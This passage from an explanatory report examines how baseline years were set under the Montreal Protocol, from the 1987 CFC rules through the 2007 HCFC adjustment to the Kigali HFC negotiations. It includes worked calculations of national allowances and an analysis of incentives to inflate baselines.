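- its output does not raise the country's consumption above 0.5 kilograms per person a year.

The next paragraph of the *Montreal Protocol* also required the country to notify the treaty's secretariat by the time it made the addition.

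Suppose a country of 50 million people produced and used 10,000 weighted tonnes in 1986 and had contracted for a plant to make another 8,000. Adding the plant's output raises its production baseline to 18,000 tonnes, so after the 50 per cent cut it may produce 9,000 tonnes instead of 5,000. If the plant instead made 20,000 tonnes for the home market, the country could add only 15,000 to its baseline, because its consumption ceiling is 25,000 tonnes.

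McDonald describes the half kilogram as a limit on the addition alone, but the treaty applies it to the country's total consumption, which excludes heavy users. Americans used about 1.3 kilograms of CFCs and halons per person in 1986, so the United States could not have used the clause to supply its own market.

The clause suited the Soviet Union. A five-year plan counts as national legislation, and for a population of roughly 280 million the ceiling was about 140,000 tonnes. The 1975 estimate put Soviet consumption of CFC-11 and CFC-12 at 38,510 tonnes, so consumption was probably still well below the ceiling after a decade of growth. Press reports at the time linked the clause to the Soviet plants. The Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer* listed the plants' completion among the treaty's loopholes.

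The clause conceded much less than the Soviet Union had asked for. A baseline year after entry into force would have let any country count any new plant, as well as extra output from old ones. The clause's deadline for legislation fell before the April session, so a government could not qualify by writing a plant into law after the talks became serious. At most, it could have rushed to sign a contract for a plant already in its plans.

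The clause doesn't specify which year's output from the new plant counts, so a government could gain by running the plant at full capacity when it calculated the addition, much as the HFC-23 projects gained from a high output figure. The clause covered only named plants with a completion deadline, which confined that incentive to a few sites.

### How the United States divided its limit

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used 1986 as the baseline for individual companies as well as for the country. It proposed its rules in December 1987 and issued them on 1 August 1988. Each producer's quota for a given year was the treaty's percentage for that year of the producer's own weighted output in 1986.

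A company that made 50,000 weighted tonnes of CFCs in 1986 could make 50,000 a year from July 1989, 40,000 from July 1993 and 25,000 from July 1998. It could choose its mix of CFCs within these limits and trade its quota with other companies.

Because 1986 had ended almost a year before the EPA proposed the rules, no company could enlarge its share by producing more. This prevented the race to increase production that occurs when a government allocates a national limit according to future output. But each company's share then depended on a single year, even if that year had been unusual for the company. A company that had made no CFCs in 1986 had to buy quota from one that had.

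The quotas also favored the existing producers. Total supply was going to fall, so prices would rise, and the companies that held the quotas would collect the difference. David Doniger of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, put the possible windfall at $2 billion to $6 billion over ten years, according to Ogden. Ogden added that the windfall might never appear, because the companies would earn more on each tonne but sell fewer tonnes. He also worried that high profits on CFCs would tempt producers to delay the substitutes. Nangle discusses auctions and fees, either of which could have moved some of that money to the government without changing the baseline year.

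## Choosing later years for developing countries: CFCs and HCFCs

In the mid-1980s the average person in China used about 0.02 kilograms of CFCs a year, while the average American used 0.84. Freezing every country at its 1986 level would have made that difference legally binding. Even after the 50 per cent cut that developed countries accepted in 1987, an American would have had 21 times the allowance of someone in China.

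Rowlands, in *International Regime Formation*, takes these figures from a study for the EPA. It put the EC at 0.85 kilograms, Japan at 0.48, Mexico at 0.07 and Egypt at 0.06. (The American figure is lower than the 1.3 kilograms given earlier partly because it leaves out halons.)

### The developing countries' case

At first, most developing countries thought the ozone layer was a concern for rich countries. In 1977 Bangladesh's representative told UNEP's governing council that the argument about spray cans was "simply not relevant" to a poor nation facing floods and tidal waves. Some governments also suspected that rich countries were using environmental concerns to hold back poor countries' development.

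By 1987 several developing countries were making CFCs themselves and planned to make far more. Cheng Zheng-Kang, a law professor who drafted many of China's environmental laws, said in 1989 that China planned to increase refrigerator production tenfold in a decade. Benedick, the American negotiator, later wrote that Chinese CFC use had been growing by 20 per cent a year. At that rate, China's use would have risen more than tenfold between 1986 and 1999, when the developing countries' freeze began. A freeze at the 1986 level would then have required China to cut its use by about 90 per cent immediately. The ten-year delay would therefore have helped little without a later baseline.

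China and India made their case most forcefully at a London conference in March 1989, before either had joined the treaty. Liu Ming Pu, a Chinese environmental official, asked for a fund, paid for by rich countries, that would research alternatives and hand over the technology for free. India's environment minister, Ziul Rahman Ansari, said that this followed the principle of "polluter pays", which rich countries already applied at home, and was not charity. Margaret Thatcher, whose government opposed a new fund, conceded at the same conference that countries that had already industrialised could not expect others to pay for the damage.

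The arguments Rowlands records are more about growth, fairness and money than about the baseline year. Missing data may also have been a reason not to choose 1986, but evidence of that concern is easier to find in the 2007 HCFC talks.

Developed countries had a practical reason to give way. CFC plants were small, quick to build and quick to pay for themselves, so a large country outside the treaty could have built enough of them to cancel much of its benefit. In April 1987 Canada proposed exempting developing countries for five years, or until they used 0.1 kilograms per person. The final text raised these limits to ten years and 0.3 kilograms. Eight developing countries signed on the first day, but China and India refused to join without funding. In June 1990 the parties agreed on a fund of $160 million over three years, rising to $240 million if those two joined.

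### The lower of two figures

The 0.3 kilograms also serve as a ceiling on a developing country's CFC baseline, which is otherwise its 1995–1997 average. UNEP's *Annex I* (1997) applies the same ceiling to the production baseline. Suppose two countries each produced 5,000, 7,000 and 9,000 weighted tonnes in the three years:

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 20 million | 100 million |
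| Average output | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| Ceiling (0.3 kg per person) | 6,000 | 30,000 |
| Production baseline | 6,000 | 7,000 |
| Baseline if it makes 1,500 tonnes more in 1997 | 6,000 | 7,500 |

The ceiling determines country A's baseline, so the extra 1,500 tonnes don't raise it. Country A could even have made 3,000 tonnes less over the three years and kept the same baseline. In country B, every extra tonne raises the baseline.

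Overproducing can raise a country's baseline from the average it would otherwise have had up to the ceiling, but no further. A country already at 0.28 kilograms per person can raise its baseline by about 7 per cent, while one at 0.02 kilograms, like China in the mid-1980s, can raise it fifteenfold. Rowlands estimates that China could have made about 350,000 tonnes a year by 1999 without breaking the rule, more than the United States made before the treaty. The ceiling therefore constrained poor, populous countries least, because they had the most room to expand.

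The ceiling added very little for consumption, because a country that kept to the yearly limit during the delay could not average more than 0.3 kilograms per person anyway. It mattered more for production, since an exporter can make much more gas than its own people use.

### CFC output in 1995–1997

An extra tonne of CFCs in these years was worth less than an extra tonne of HFCs under Kigali. According to a table on the blog dramarnathgiri (2013), developing countries' limits stood at 100 per cent of the baseline from July 1999, 50 per cent from 2005 and 15 per cent from 2007. They reached zero in 2010. One extra tonne in one baseline year therefore yields:

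((5.5 × 100%) + (2 × 50%) + (3 × 15%)) ÷ 3 = about 2.3 tonnes

Exporters had even less reason to overproduce. Until September 1997 the only baseline was for consumption, which subtracts exports, so an exported tonne added nothing to it. If a country's CFC production rose in 1995 or 1996 because it was exporting more, the country was probably not trying to inflate its baseline, unless it foresaw the production rule.

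The Environmental Investigation Agency nevertheless believed that some countries had done so. EIA's *An Early Freeze to Stop the Warming* (2007) describes a "conspicuous" bump in production shortly before and during the baseline years. The supporting chart shows consumption, not production, in a single unnamed developing country. That country is not China, because the chart's scale stops at 2,500 weighted tonnes and China already consumed some 20,000 tonnes a decade earlier (about a billion people using 0.02 kilograms each).

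A bump like this also has innocent explanations. Use was growing in many developing countries until the freeze and the fund's projects pushed it down, so we would expect a peak near 1997 even if nobody was thinking about the baseline. Smuggling could add to it, because gas smuggled out of a developing country leaves no export record and so stays in that country's consumption figure. DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, describes a thriving black market in ozone-depleting chemicals.

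The fund gave producers another possible reason to keep output high. It paid them to close CFC plants and, according to the American climate policy group C2ES (2015), based the payments on lost revenue and the early retirement of the plants. A busy plant would lose more revenue by closing than an idle one. In China, some of this money went into a new factory for HFC-134a.

1998 is the best year for telling these explanations apart, because it fell after the baseline years but before the freeze. A country that had raised output only to increase its baseline would have cut back that year, whereas one with growing demand would not have. To test this for China and India, we would need to check whether the production they reported to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office, rose above its earlier trend in 1995 and dropped back in 1998. We cannot tell from EIA's chart whether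 this happened in either country.

### Why the parties dropped 2015 as the HCFC baseline year

The first HCFC rule for developing countries gave producers a much stronger incentive to raise their baseline. It used a single baseline year, 2015, and EPA's *Montreal Adjustment* describes the schedule as a freeze at that year's level until 2040. One extra tonne in 2015 would have added 24 tonnes of later allowance, more than four times the Kigali figure. Producers also knew the baseline year two decades ahead.

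Meanwhile, HCFC use was growing much faster than projected. In 1998 the treaty's technical panel projected use of 163,000 tonnes in 2015. Its later estimates exceeded 700,000 tonnes, according to Kaniaru, Shende and Zaelke in *Landmark Agreement To Strengthen Montreal Protocol Provides Powerful Climate Mitigation*. They attribute the growth partly to rising incomes in developing countries and partly to the HFC-23 credits. The switch from CFCs to HCFCs also contributed. EIA's investigators found HCFCs on sale in the Middle East and Latin America for as little as $1 per kilogram.

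In March 2007 nine countries submitted six proposals for a faster phase-out. EIA's *HCFC Phase-out* (2007) compares their terms for developing countries:

| Proposal | Baseline | Freeze |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina and Brazil | 2010 | 2012 |
| Iceland, Norway and Switzerland | 2014, or 152% of 2005 if lower | 2015 |
| Mauritania | 2015, or 2006 plus an unspecified percentage if lower | 2016 |
| Mauritius | Average of 2010–2012 | 2016 |
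| Micronesia | 2015, or 2006 plus an unspecified percentage if lower | 2016 |
| United States | 2010 | 2011 |

None of the six proposals relied on a past year alone, but three used one to set a ceiling. The most interesting, from Iceland, Norway and Switzerland, capped a country's baseline at 152 per cent of its 2005 level. EIA projected that use would grow by 10.9 per cent a year, reaching about two and a half times the 2005 level in 2014. A country growing at that rate would have been well above the ceiling in 2014, so it could not have raised its baseline by overproducing. The baseline would still have counted growth since 2005, up to 52 per cent.

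EIA preferred 2005 with a modest allowance for growth, because countries had already reported their figures for that year and the total was "a concrete number". By September it was recommending a 2007 baseline and a freeze in 2008. It calculated that moving the baseline from 2010 to 2007 and the freeze from 2011 to 2008 would avoid 1.1 million tonnes of HCFCs. It also warned that a future baseline year would encourage countries to inflate either their production or their reports of it.

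Governments seem to have worried more about growth than about cheating. EPA's *Montreal Protocol Amendments* presents the American proposal, which had an earlier baseline as one of its four elements, as a way to speed up the phase-out. Kaniaru and colleagues describe a fear that, without quick action, developing countries would struggle to meet even the old 2016 freeze.

### The 2007 bargain

The parties settled the baseline in Montreal in September 2007. According to IISD's *Summary report, 17–21 September 2007* (2007), a record of the talks by a Canadian-based research institute, the United States suggested 2008–2009, while many developing countries wanted 2009–2010 or later. Delegates also questioned the accuracy of HCFC data from before 2007. This was a real objection to using 2005, because that baseline would have depended on those data.

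The voting rules let developing countries block any baseline that most of them opposed. The parties can tighten an existing schedule through an "adjustment", which binds every party without ratification. DeSombre explains that an adjustment needs the support of two-thirds of the parties, including majorities of both the developing and the developed countries.

On the last evening the parties accepted the later baseline, 2009–2010, in exchange for deeper cuts. UNEP's *Annex III* (2007) freezes developing countries at the average for those two years, starting in 2013, and then lowers the limit to 90 per cent of that average in 2015, 65 per cent in 2020 and 32.5 per cent in 2025. From 2030 to 2039 they may use an average of 2.5 per cent a year to service old equipment. Over the whole schedule, the limits add up to 11.6 times the annual baseline. An extra tonne in either baseline year raises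 the average by half a tonne, so it adds about 5.8 tonnes to a country's total allowance.

The parties thus cut the reward for overproducing by about three-quarters, from 24 tonnes to 5.8, even though the baseline years were still in the future. The new schedule alone would have cut it to 11.6 tonnes, and averaging over two years halved that. The parties did not include a ceiling. At EIA's growth rate, the 2009–2010 average would be about 160 per cent of the 2005 level, so the 152 per cent ceiling would have produced nearly the same baseline without rewarding extra output, but only if the 2005 data were sound.

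Developing countries got several things in return. In UNEP's *Decision XIX/6*, the parties promised:

- money from the fund that would be "stable and sufficient" to meet all agreed extra costs;
- technology transfer on fair and most favourable conditions;
- help with surveys to make the baseline data more reliable;
- changes to the rules that had denied money to plants built after 1995 and to companies that had already received help to leave CFCs.

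China was the largest HCFC producer and the main opponent of a faster phase-out. IISD reports that China was more flexible than some had expected and secured commitments on funding and alternatives. Russia, which could not draw on the fund, complained of the difficulty but did not actively oppose the deal.

The change for plants built after 1995 weakened funding cut-offs as a warning to companies planning new factories. Because the parties have moved one cut-off date, companies have some reason to hope that they will move others, including Kigali's cut-offs of 2020 and 2024.

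### HCFC output around 2009 and 2010

Producers had about 15 months between the deal and the first baseline year. Many could increase production in that short time without building a factory because they had spare capacity. EIA estimated in 2007 that HCFC capacity was as much as double reported production, with 368,000 tonnes of capacity in China alone, more than the whole world had produced in 2005.

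They also had a reason to want a larger baseline. If output grew by 10.9 per cent a year, it would be almost 30 per cent above the 2009–2010 average by 2012, and the 2013 freeze would require a cut of nearly a quarter. None of this shows that they inflated the baseline.

China's baseline can be roughly estimated from later quotas. In 2019 eleven Chinese companies held quotas for 266,821 tonnes of HCFC-22, according to CCR, a Chinese chemical industry magazine. China's limit that year was 90 per cent of its baseline for all HCFCs together. If HCFC-22 was also cut by 10 per cent, its 2009–2010 average was about 296,000 tonnes, though the government may have cut some gases more than others. We cannot tell from this average whether output jumped in those two years or followed its trend.

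Growing demand for air conditioners was also raising output. Most of the HFC-23 projects were still earning credits, which gave plants an incentive to produce up to their creditable limits, but that incentive had existed for years and would not explain a sudden rise in 2009. The recession of 2008–2009 probably lowered output, so it could have stayed on trend in 2009 even if some producers were increasing their production.

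Factory output is also a poor guide to the baseline, because the treaty doesn't count gas that other factories use up as a raw material. Kaniaru and colleagues put this at about half of all HCFC-22, and much of that half goes into plastics such as Teflon. More demand for Teflon would therefore raise HCFC-22 output without raising any baseline. A producer could also raise the baseline without making more gas, by reporting that gas sold to a plastics plant was sold as refrigerant.

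HCFC output in 2011 and 2012, after the baseline years and before the freeze, could help show whether baselines were inflated. If Chinese or Indian output of HCFCs for controlled uses fell in those years while sales of air conditioners kept rising, inflation would be the most likely explanation. Continued growth in output would suggest demand was the cause, although companies could also have been stockpiling before the freeze.

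The companies had reason to want large quotas. CCR reports that when China introduced production quotas for HCFCs in 2013, supply ran short and prices rose significantly.

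## Negotiating the HFC baseline years at Kigali

Micronesia and Mauritius first proposed limiting HFCs under the treaty in 2009, but the parties did not bargain over the details until they met in Vienna in July 2016. By then 41 parties had submitted four formal proposals. UNEP's *Updated consolidation of the amendment proposals submitted by parties* (2016) calls them the North American (from Canada, Mexico and the United States), Indian, European Union and Island States proposals. The parties had less than three months until the October meeting in Kigali, where they hoped to adopt an amendment.

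Most of the disagreement was about developing countries. The treaty's technical panel estimated how much each proposal would avoid by 2050, and what the developing countries' share of the work would cost the treaty's fund. These are its figures, from IISD's *Montreal Protocol MOP 28* (2016):

| Proposal | Avoided in developed countries (billion tonnes CO2-equivalent) | Avoided in developing countries | Cost to the fund ($ billion) |
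|---|---|---|---|
| North American | 10.7 | 75.9 | 3.4–5.3 |
| Island States | 12.5 | 74.9 | 4.6–7.0 |
| European Union | 11.5 | 53.3 | 5.6–8.5 |
| Indian | 10.0 | 26.1 | 9.3–14.2 |

The best and worst proposals differ by only 2.5 billion tonnes for developed countries, but by almost 50 billion tonnes for developing countries. The baseline years account for only part of the developing-country gap, because the proposals also had different freeze dates and cuts.

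### The proposals after Vienna

The Vienna talks produced more options for developing countries instead of fewer. UNEP's *Party proposals regarding baselines, freeze dates and first reduction steps* lists where each group stood at the end:

| For | Proposed by | Baseline years | First limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developing countries | African Group, Pacific islands, 14 Latin American countries, EU, and seven other developed countries including the United States and Japan | 2017–2019 | Freeze in 2021 |
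| Developing countries | Malaysia, Indonesia, Brazil, Argentina, English-speaking Caribbean, Cuba | 2021–2023 | Freeze in 2025 |
| Developing countries | China, Pakistan | 2019–2025 | Freeze in 2025–2026 |
| Developing countries | Gulf Cooperation Council | 2024–2026 | Freeze in 2028 |
| Developing countries | Iran | 2024–2027 | Freeze in 2029 |
| Developing countries | India | 2028–2030 | Freeze in 2031 |
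| Developed countries | EU and the same seven developed countries | 2011–2013 | 90% of baseline in 2019 |
| Developed countries | Russia, Belarus | 2009–2013 | Freeze in 2020 |

If HFC use had kept growing by 10 per cent a year, the HFC part of a 2028–2030 baseline would have been almost three times as large as that of a 2017–2019 baseline.

China and Iran proposed ranges longer than three years, but the parties had broadly agreed to average three consecutive years. China's baseline could have been any three-year period from 2019–2021 to 2023–2025. According to IISD's *3rd Extraordinary Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2016), one option in Vienna was to let each country choose its own three years within a range. A country that could choose after seeing its figures would naturally pick the three highest.

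Within the week, Indonesia and Brazil moved from supporting India's proposal to backing 2021–2023. Kuwait suggested waiting until developed countries were 70 to 80 per cent of the way through their own phase-down. If that meant cuts of 70 to 80 per cent, developing countries would have waited until between 2029 and 2034 under the schedule the parties later adopted.

### Why developed countries took 2011–2013

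The North American and Island States proposals already used 2011–2013 for developed countries, while the EU proposal used a four-year average. In Vienna, many developed countries favoured averaging several past years because HFC use fluctuates from year to year. They also had the data to do this. The EU had collected figures on HFC imports and exports since 2006, and Australia had good data from 2004. The EU wanted four years because its 28 members reported on different cycles and a longer period would give a more accurate baseline.

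IISD records no one explaining the choice of these three years. They were probably the latest years with complete figures when governments drafted their proposals. China concluded that the choice hardly mattered, because most of the proposals would give developed countries about the same amount.

India originally proposed 2013–2015 as the baseline years for developed countries, according to ACHR News (2015). It submitted the proposal in April 2015, when companies could still have raised their output for the last baseline year. All three years were over by the time of the Kigali meeting.

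Belarus was the only developed country that asked for a future baseline. It had no system for counting HFC imports and exports, so it suggested a 2020 baseline and a phase-down starting in 2028. Armenia had the same problem but pointed out that most countries had also lacked such systems when the parties set the CFC baselines. Belarus then joined Russia in asking for a 2009–2013 baseline.

In Kigali, Belarus, Russia and three of their neighbours accepted 2011–2013 as their baseline years in return for a larger HCFC share in their baselines and a looser first limit. That limit was 95 per cent of baseline in 2020, when other developed countries were at 90 per cent. The parties thus gave these countries higher limits without letting them raise their baselines by producing more.

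### How the past baseline for developing countries disappeared

When the Vienna talks opened, the parties could still have chosen past years as the baseline for developing countries. Dialogue Earth's *Hurdles remain for global clampdown on hazardous refrigerants*, by Vaibhav Chaturvedi of CEEW, a research institute in New Delhi, contrasts India's proposed baseline of 2028–2030 with the "historical baseline" in the other formal proposals. During the talks, the United States said that the parties could calculate baselines from historical data, as they had before.

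By the end of the week the United States, the EU and their allies were proposing 2017–2019 as the baseline years for developing countries. They told those countries that this would give them a higher baseline than the North American proposal did, allow for some growth and help with the lack of data. After that, no group's proposal in the table used past years for developing countries.

*Major climate commitment closer to adoption in 2016*, by the campaign group EIA, attributes the choice of future baseline years to missing data. Egypt, Indonesia, Kenya, Malaysia and Saudi Arabia told the Vienna meeting that they lacked reliable figures, and several had no system for counting HFCs.

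The lack of data was a good reason to wait a year or two. But Senegal expected many of the missing inventories by 2017, and the treaty's fund was helping 129 countries carry out surveys. Chile, which was preparing a detailed inventory, was content with any three years between 2016 and 2020. Missing data can explain why the parties gave up on 2011–2013 for developing countries, but not why they chose baseline years as late as 2024–2026.

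### The case for later years

India's best argument was that its people used very little HFC. The Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth cites a 2014 study by IHS Chemicals that put use at about 470 grams per person in developed countries, 117 in China and 17 in India. If India's figure had grown by 10 per cent a year, it would have reached about 71 grams in 2029, the middle of India's proposed baseline years. That is 15 per cent of the developed countries' figure, and from 2036 developed countries may use only 15 per cent of their baseline. So even under its own proposal, India would have frozen its use per person at roughly the level developed countries must eventually reach.

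The same figures weaken the case for giving China later baseline years. China's use per person was already seven times India's, and Chaturvedi writes that China's growth was slowing while India's was just taking off.

India also wanted cheap, patent-free alternatives to HFCs, and doubted that these would exist within the five-year grace period in the North American proposal. CEEW estimated that switching would cost €12 billion between 2015 and 2050 under India's proposal and €32–34 billion under the others. More efficient equipment would save €49 billion and €53–54 billion respectively, so the net saving would be larger under India's proposal, at €37 billion compared with about €20 billion.

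The technical panel found the opposite, that earlier action was cheaper. Both findings may be right, though Down To Earth's *HFC phase down* treats them as contradictory. The panel estimated what the fund would pay to convert factories, and a growing industry has more factories to convert each year. CEEW looked at the cost of the switch across whole sectors, mostly car air conditioning, where the future price of the new refrigerant was very uncertain. Each conversion could become cheaper with time while the fund's total bill still rose. CEEW's totals also stop at 2050, so some of the saving may only be costs delayed past that year.

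Many developing countries were still moving from HCFCs to HFCs, which gave them another reason to want later years. The EU acknowledged that an early baseline would include little or no HFC use for some of them, and the HCFC part of the baseline was meant to make up for this. A later baseline gives more credit to a country that switched to HFCs than to one whose companies skipped them for better alternatives.

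Hot countries also worried about finding alternatives that suited their climate, and the United Arab Emirates said that few did. However, the parties had already agreed in principle in April 2016 to exempt some equipment in hot countries from the HFC limits. The final exemption covers countries where the average monthly peak temperature is above 35°C for at least two months a year. It lasts four years from the freeze, and the parties can extend it. Because of this exemption, heat was also a weak reason for a later baseline.

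The best practical argument for later baseline years was that they would keep the large producers in the deal. The Centre for Science and Environment estimated that China alone accounted for 60 per cent of developing countries' HFC consumption. More than 100 countries supported 2017–2019, but a strict baseline for those countries would have achieved little if China and India had stayed out. Chaturvedi suggested accepting India's proposal and tightening it once the technology was clearer, much as the parties had tightened the CFC schedule.

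### The case for earlier years

Earlier baseline years would have included less growth. With HFC growth of 10 per cent a year, the HFC part of a 2024–2026 baseline is 95 per cent larger than in a 2017–2019 baseline. The 2017–2019 period would also have begun only eleven weeks after the Kigali agreement, too soon for a company to build a new factory for 2017. Producers could still have raised output at existing plants, and they would have had time to add capacity for 2019.

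Mexico argued that developing countries would benefit from moving early because they would get money from the fund sooner, and that a long delay would leave them with old technology as developed countries moved to equipment without HFCs. Switzerland argued that if developed countries stopped buying HFCs long before developing countries had to cut production, factories in developing countries would lose those customers or have to change products without help from the fund.

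The African Group's support for 2017–2019 makes sense in this light, although Chaturvedi expected Africa's rapid growth to begin only after about 25 years. A late baseline would have given African countries a larger allowance, but most import their refrigerants and equipment. They probably had more to gain from early funding and a quick shift to alternatives in the world market.

### Did anyone warn about extra production?

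EIA had warned in 2007 that a future HCFC baseline would encourage countries to inflate it. IISD's summaries of the Vienna and Kigali meetings don't record any delegate giving the same warning about HFCs.

Burkina Faso and Mexico came closest to warning that producers might try to raise their baselines. According to IISD's summary, they were concerned that India's proposal "allows for future exponential growth of HFCs". Such efforts by producers could add to that growth, but ordinary demand alone would have justified the concern. The summary records no reply from India.

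China and Saudi Arabia warned that, in developed countries, starting with a cut in 2019 or having no freeze at all would lead companies to sharply increase imports or production. Such a spike could not have raised a 2011–2013 baseline.

In Kigali, someone apparently asked the technical panel about late baselines, and the panel answered that it "did not look at the impact of proposed late Article 5 baselines". The question may have been about extra production, or only about the growth that a later baseline would include.

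Delegates could have raised the problem in private, since they did much of the bargaining over baselines in informal sessions. The argument would also have been awkward for the countries that wanted earlier years, because their own proposal of 2017–2019 was a future baseline open to the same objection, though it gave producers less time to act. The parties' cut-off dates for funding new capacity were some deterrent, but only to companies that would have had to build it.

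### From six proposals to two groups

On 11 October, the second day of the Kigali meeting, Kuwait presented a joint position for the developing countries that proposed two baselines, 2020–2022 and 2024–2026. China explained that the countries' positions were too diverse for a single baseline and that each country could choose whichever of the two suited it.

Developed countries hesitated because they did not know which countries would choose which baseline. Canada said this made it hard to negotiate or to judge the climate benefit. A later baseline would reduce that benefit greatly if China chose it, but very little if only a few small consumers did. Brazil replied that developing countries were still settling the details among themselves.

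India offered to move its baseline from 2028–2030 to 2024–2026. In return, according to Down To Earth, it wanted more money, help with technology, and a 70 per cent cut by developed countries by 2027, three years earlier than they had proposed. Developed countries had not accepted this when the magazine reported it. The final schedule requires them to cut by 70 per cent from 2029, one year earlier than they had proposed and two years later than India had asked.

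The Shakti Foundation, an Indian energy policy group, notes that India moved its baseline four years earlier and its freeze three. In 2015, India had only just signalled that it would accept any HFC limit under the treaty.

Developed countries mainly offered money in exchange for earlier baseline years. In Vienna the United States said early finance would go with early start dates. Its secretary of state, John Kerry, said governments providing about three-quarters of the fund's money had promised to add more. The Centre for Science and Environment, a research and advocacy group in New Delhi, accused developed countries of using the "lure of early finance" and the exemption for hot countries to isolate countries that wanted a 2024–2026 baseline. The final decision provides for "sufficient additional financial resources" for developing countries, but IISD's account of it gives no amount.

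The final groups compare with the July proposals as follows:

| Countries | Proposed in July | Agreed in October |
|---|---|---|
| African Group, Pacific islands, 14 Latin American countries | 2017–2019, freeze in 2021 | 2020–2022, freeze in 2024 |
| Malaysia, Indonesia, Brazil, Argentina and others | 2021–2023, freeze in 2025 | 2020–2022, freeze in 2024 |
| China | 2019–2025, freeze in 2025–2026 | 2020–2022, freeze in 2024 |
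| Pakistan | 2019–2025, freeze in 2025–2026 | 2024–2026, freeze in 2028 |
| Gulf states | 2024–2026, freeze in 2028 | 2024–2026, freeze in 2028 |
| Iran | 2024–2027, freeze in 2029 | 2024–2026, freeze in 2028 |
| India | 2028–2030, freeze in 2031 | 2024–2026, freeze in 2028 |

The Gulf states got the years they had asked for. Pakistan got later years than it and China had jointly proposed. Indonesia, Thailand and Cambodia preferred a freeze in 2025 but did not block the agreement.

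The countries that had wanted 2017–2019 also accepted later baseline years, so that developing countries would split into only two groups. EIA's *Building a Strong Foundation for Continued Success* counts at least 80 developing countries that had called for a freeze from 2021, all of them now in Group 1. At 10 per cent annual growth, the HFC part of their baselines would be a third larger than under the 2017–2019 baseline they had proposed. The parties could have put these countries in a third group with the earlier years, but this would have done little for the climate because most of the HFCs were in China.

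### What the later years would cost the climate

On 12 October, with the talks still stuck on the two baselines, the Centre for Science and Environment argued that the dispute was hardly worth having. In Centre for Science and Environment's *Is quibbling over the 2020-22/2024-26 baseline for A5 parties worthwhile* (2016), it used the technical panel's data to compare three scenarios for developing countries:

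| Scenario | Baseline years | Freeze | Avoided over 35 years (billion tonnes CO2-equivalent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2020–2022 for all | 2025 | 64 |
| 2 | 2024–2026 for all | 2029 | 51 |
| 3 | 2020–2022 for China, 2024–2026 for the rest | 2025 for China, 2029 for the rest | 59 |

Every baseline also included 65 per cent of the HCFC baseline. Limits fell by 10 per cent three years after the freeze, 35 per cent after seven, 70 per cent after twelve and 85 per cent after sixteen. If China took the earlier baseline years, letting everyone else take the later ones would add about 5 billion tonnes, or 140 million a year, which the Centre called insignificant.

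Its third result is close to a weighted average of the other two. With 60 per cent of consumption in China and 40 per cent elsewhere, the average of 64 and 51 is 58.8. This assumes that a four-year delay has the same effect per tonne of consumption everywhere, although the effect is larger where use is growing fastest, as in India. But the Centre gave the later years to every developing country except China, while only ten countries have them in the final deal. If the cuts had followed the Centre's schedule, 5 billion tonnes would therefore be more likely too high than too low as an estimate of the effect of the deal's choice of years.

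The Centre's claim that the difference would stay broadly the same under another schedule is doubtful, because the parties adopted much slower cuts for Group 2. Group 2 countries are still allowed to use 70 per cent of their baseline in 2046, while the Centre assumed 15 per cent by then. When the yearly percentages to 2050 are added up, each tonne of annual baseline allows about 12 tonnes under the Centre's schedule and 16.6 under the real one, so each extra tonne of baseline is worth almost 40 per cent more than in the Centre's scenarios.

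The Centre's analysis also does not mention that producers might raise output in the baseline years to get a larger allowance. Suppose they raised average output in 2024–2026 by 100 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent a year. By 2050 this would add 1.2 billion tonnes of allowance under the Centre's schedule and about 1.7 billion under the real one, or about a quarter to a third of the 5 billion tonnes that the Centre called insignificant. The climate benefit would shrink by that much only if countries used the whole extra allowance, but the extra gas made in the baseline years would add to the loss.

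## Calculating, checking and correcting a baseline

After the parties agreed on baseline years at Kigali, each government had to establish how much gas its companies made, imported and exported in those years. It then had to convert the tonnes into CO2-equivalent, average the years and add a share of the country's old HCFC baseline. A mistake at any step changes the country's limit for as long as the rule lasts.

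### From tonnes of gas to a baseline

EPA's *2022 Expanded HFC Data* shows the first two steps for a single year. American factories made 151,980 tonnes of HFCs in 2022. The agency subtracted 17,150 tonnes that went into making other chemicals and 923 tonnes that companies destroyed, which left 133,907 tonnes. Weighted by warming effect, this came to 179.7 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent.

The weighted total depends heavily on the mix of gases. HFC-125 made up 14 per cent of the tonnes but 37 per cent of the weighted total, while HFC-152a made up 22 per cent of the tonnes and only 2 per cent of the weighted total. Recording the wrong gas can therefore distort a baseline even if the quantity is right. The Cook Islands reported some HFC-134a (weight 1,430) as HFC-143a (weight 4,470), according to the Montreal Protocol Implementation Committee's *Report of the Implementation Committee under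 the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2025). Correcting this error would have cut the country's baseline by 12 per cent.

The last two steps are:

baseline = average yearly HFC level + (share × HCFC baseline)

Suppose three countries each averaged 110,000 tonnes of HFCs in their baseline years and each have an HCFC baseline of 80,000 tonnes, all in CO2-equivalent:

| Country | HCFC share | HCFC part | HFC baseline |
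|---|---|---|---|
| Developing | 65% | 52,000 | 162,000 |
| Most developed | 15% | 12,000 | 122,000 |
| Russia and four neighbours | 25% | 20,000 | 130,000 |

A developed country's HCFC baseline includes 2.8 per cent of its 1989 CFC level. The HFC baseline formula in *2025年 HFCの製造数量、輸入割当の限度数量について*, a notice from Japan's economy ministry, therefore adds average HFC consumption in 2011–2013, 15 per cent of HCFC consumption in 1989, and 15 per cent of 2.8 per cent of CFC consumption in 1989. Japan's 2025 limit of 42.9 million tonnes is 60 per cent of its baseline, so the baseline is about 71.5 million tonnes. Japan's HFC limit in 2036 will still depend slightly on its CFC consumption in 1989.

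### Why HCFCs count toward an HFC limit

The parties added HCFCs "to account for HFC growth and fluctuations", according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXIV/13*. Companies that gave up HCFCs often switched to HFCs, so a country's HFC use could keep rising after the baseline years even if it installed no additional equipment.

Sixty-five per cent is also the share of their HCFC baseline that developing countries could still use from 2020 to 2024. A country using that full share could replace all those HCFCs with HFCs of the same warming effect and stay within its HFC baseline. This would be a sensible reason for choosing 65 per cent, though the decision doesn't state it.

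The formula is more generous to a country that had already switched from HCFCs to HFCs. Its new HFCs count in the 2020–2022 average, and the HCFCs they replaced still count in the added part, which is based on 2009–2010. This gives the country headroom for a switch it has already completed.

### China's baseline and its headroom

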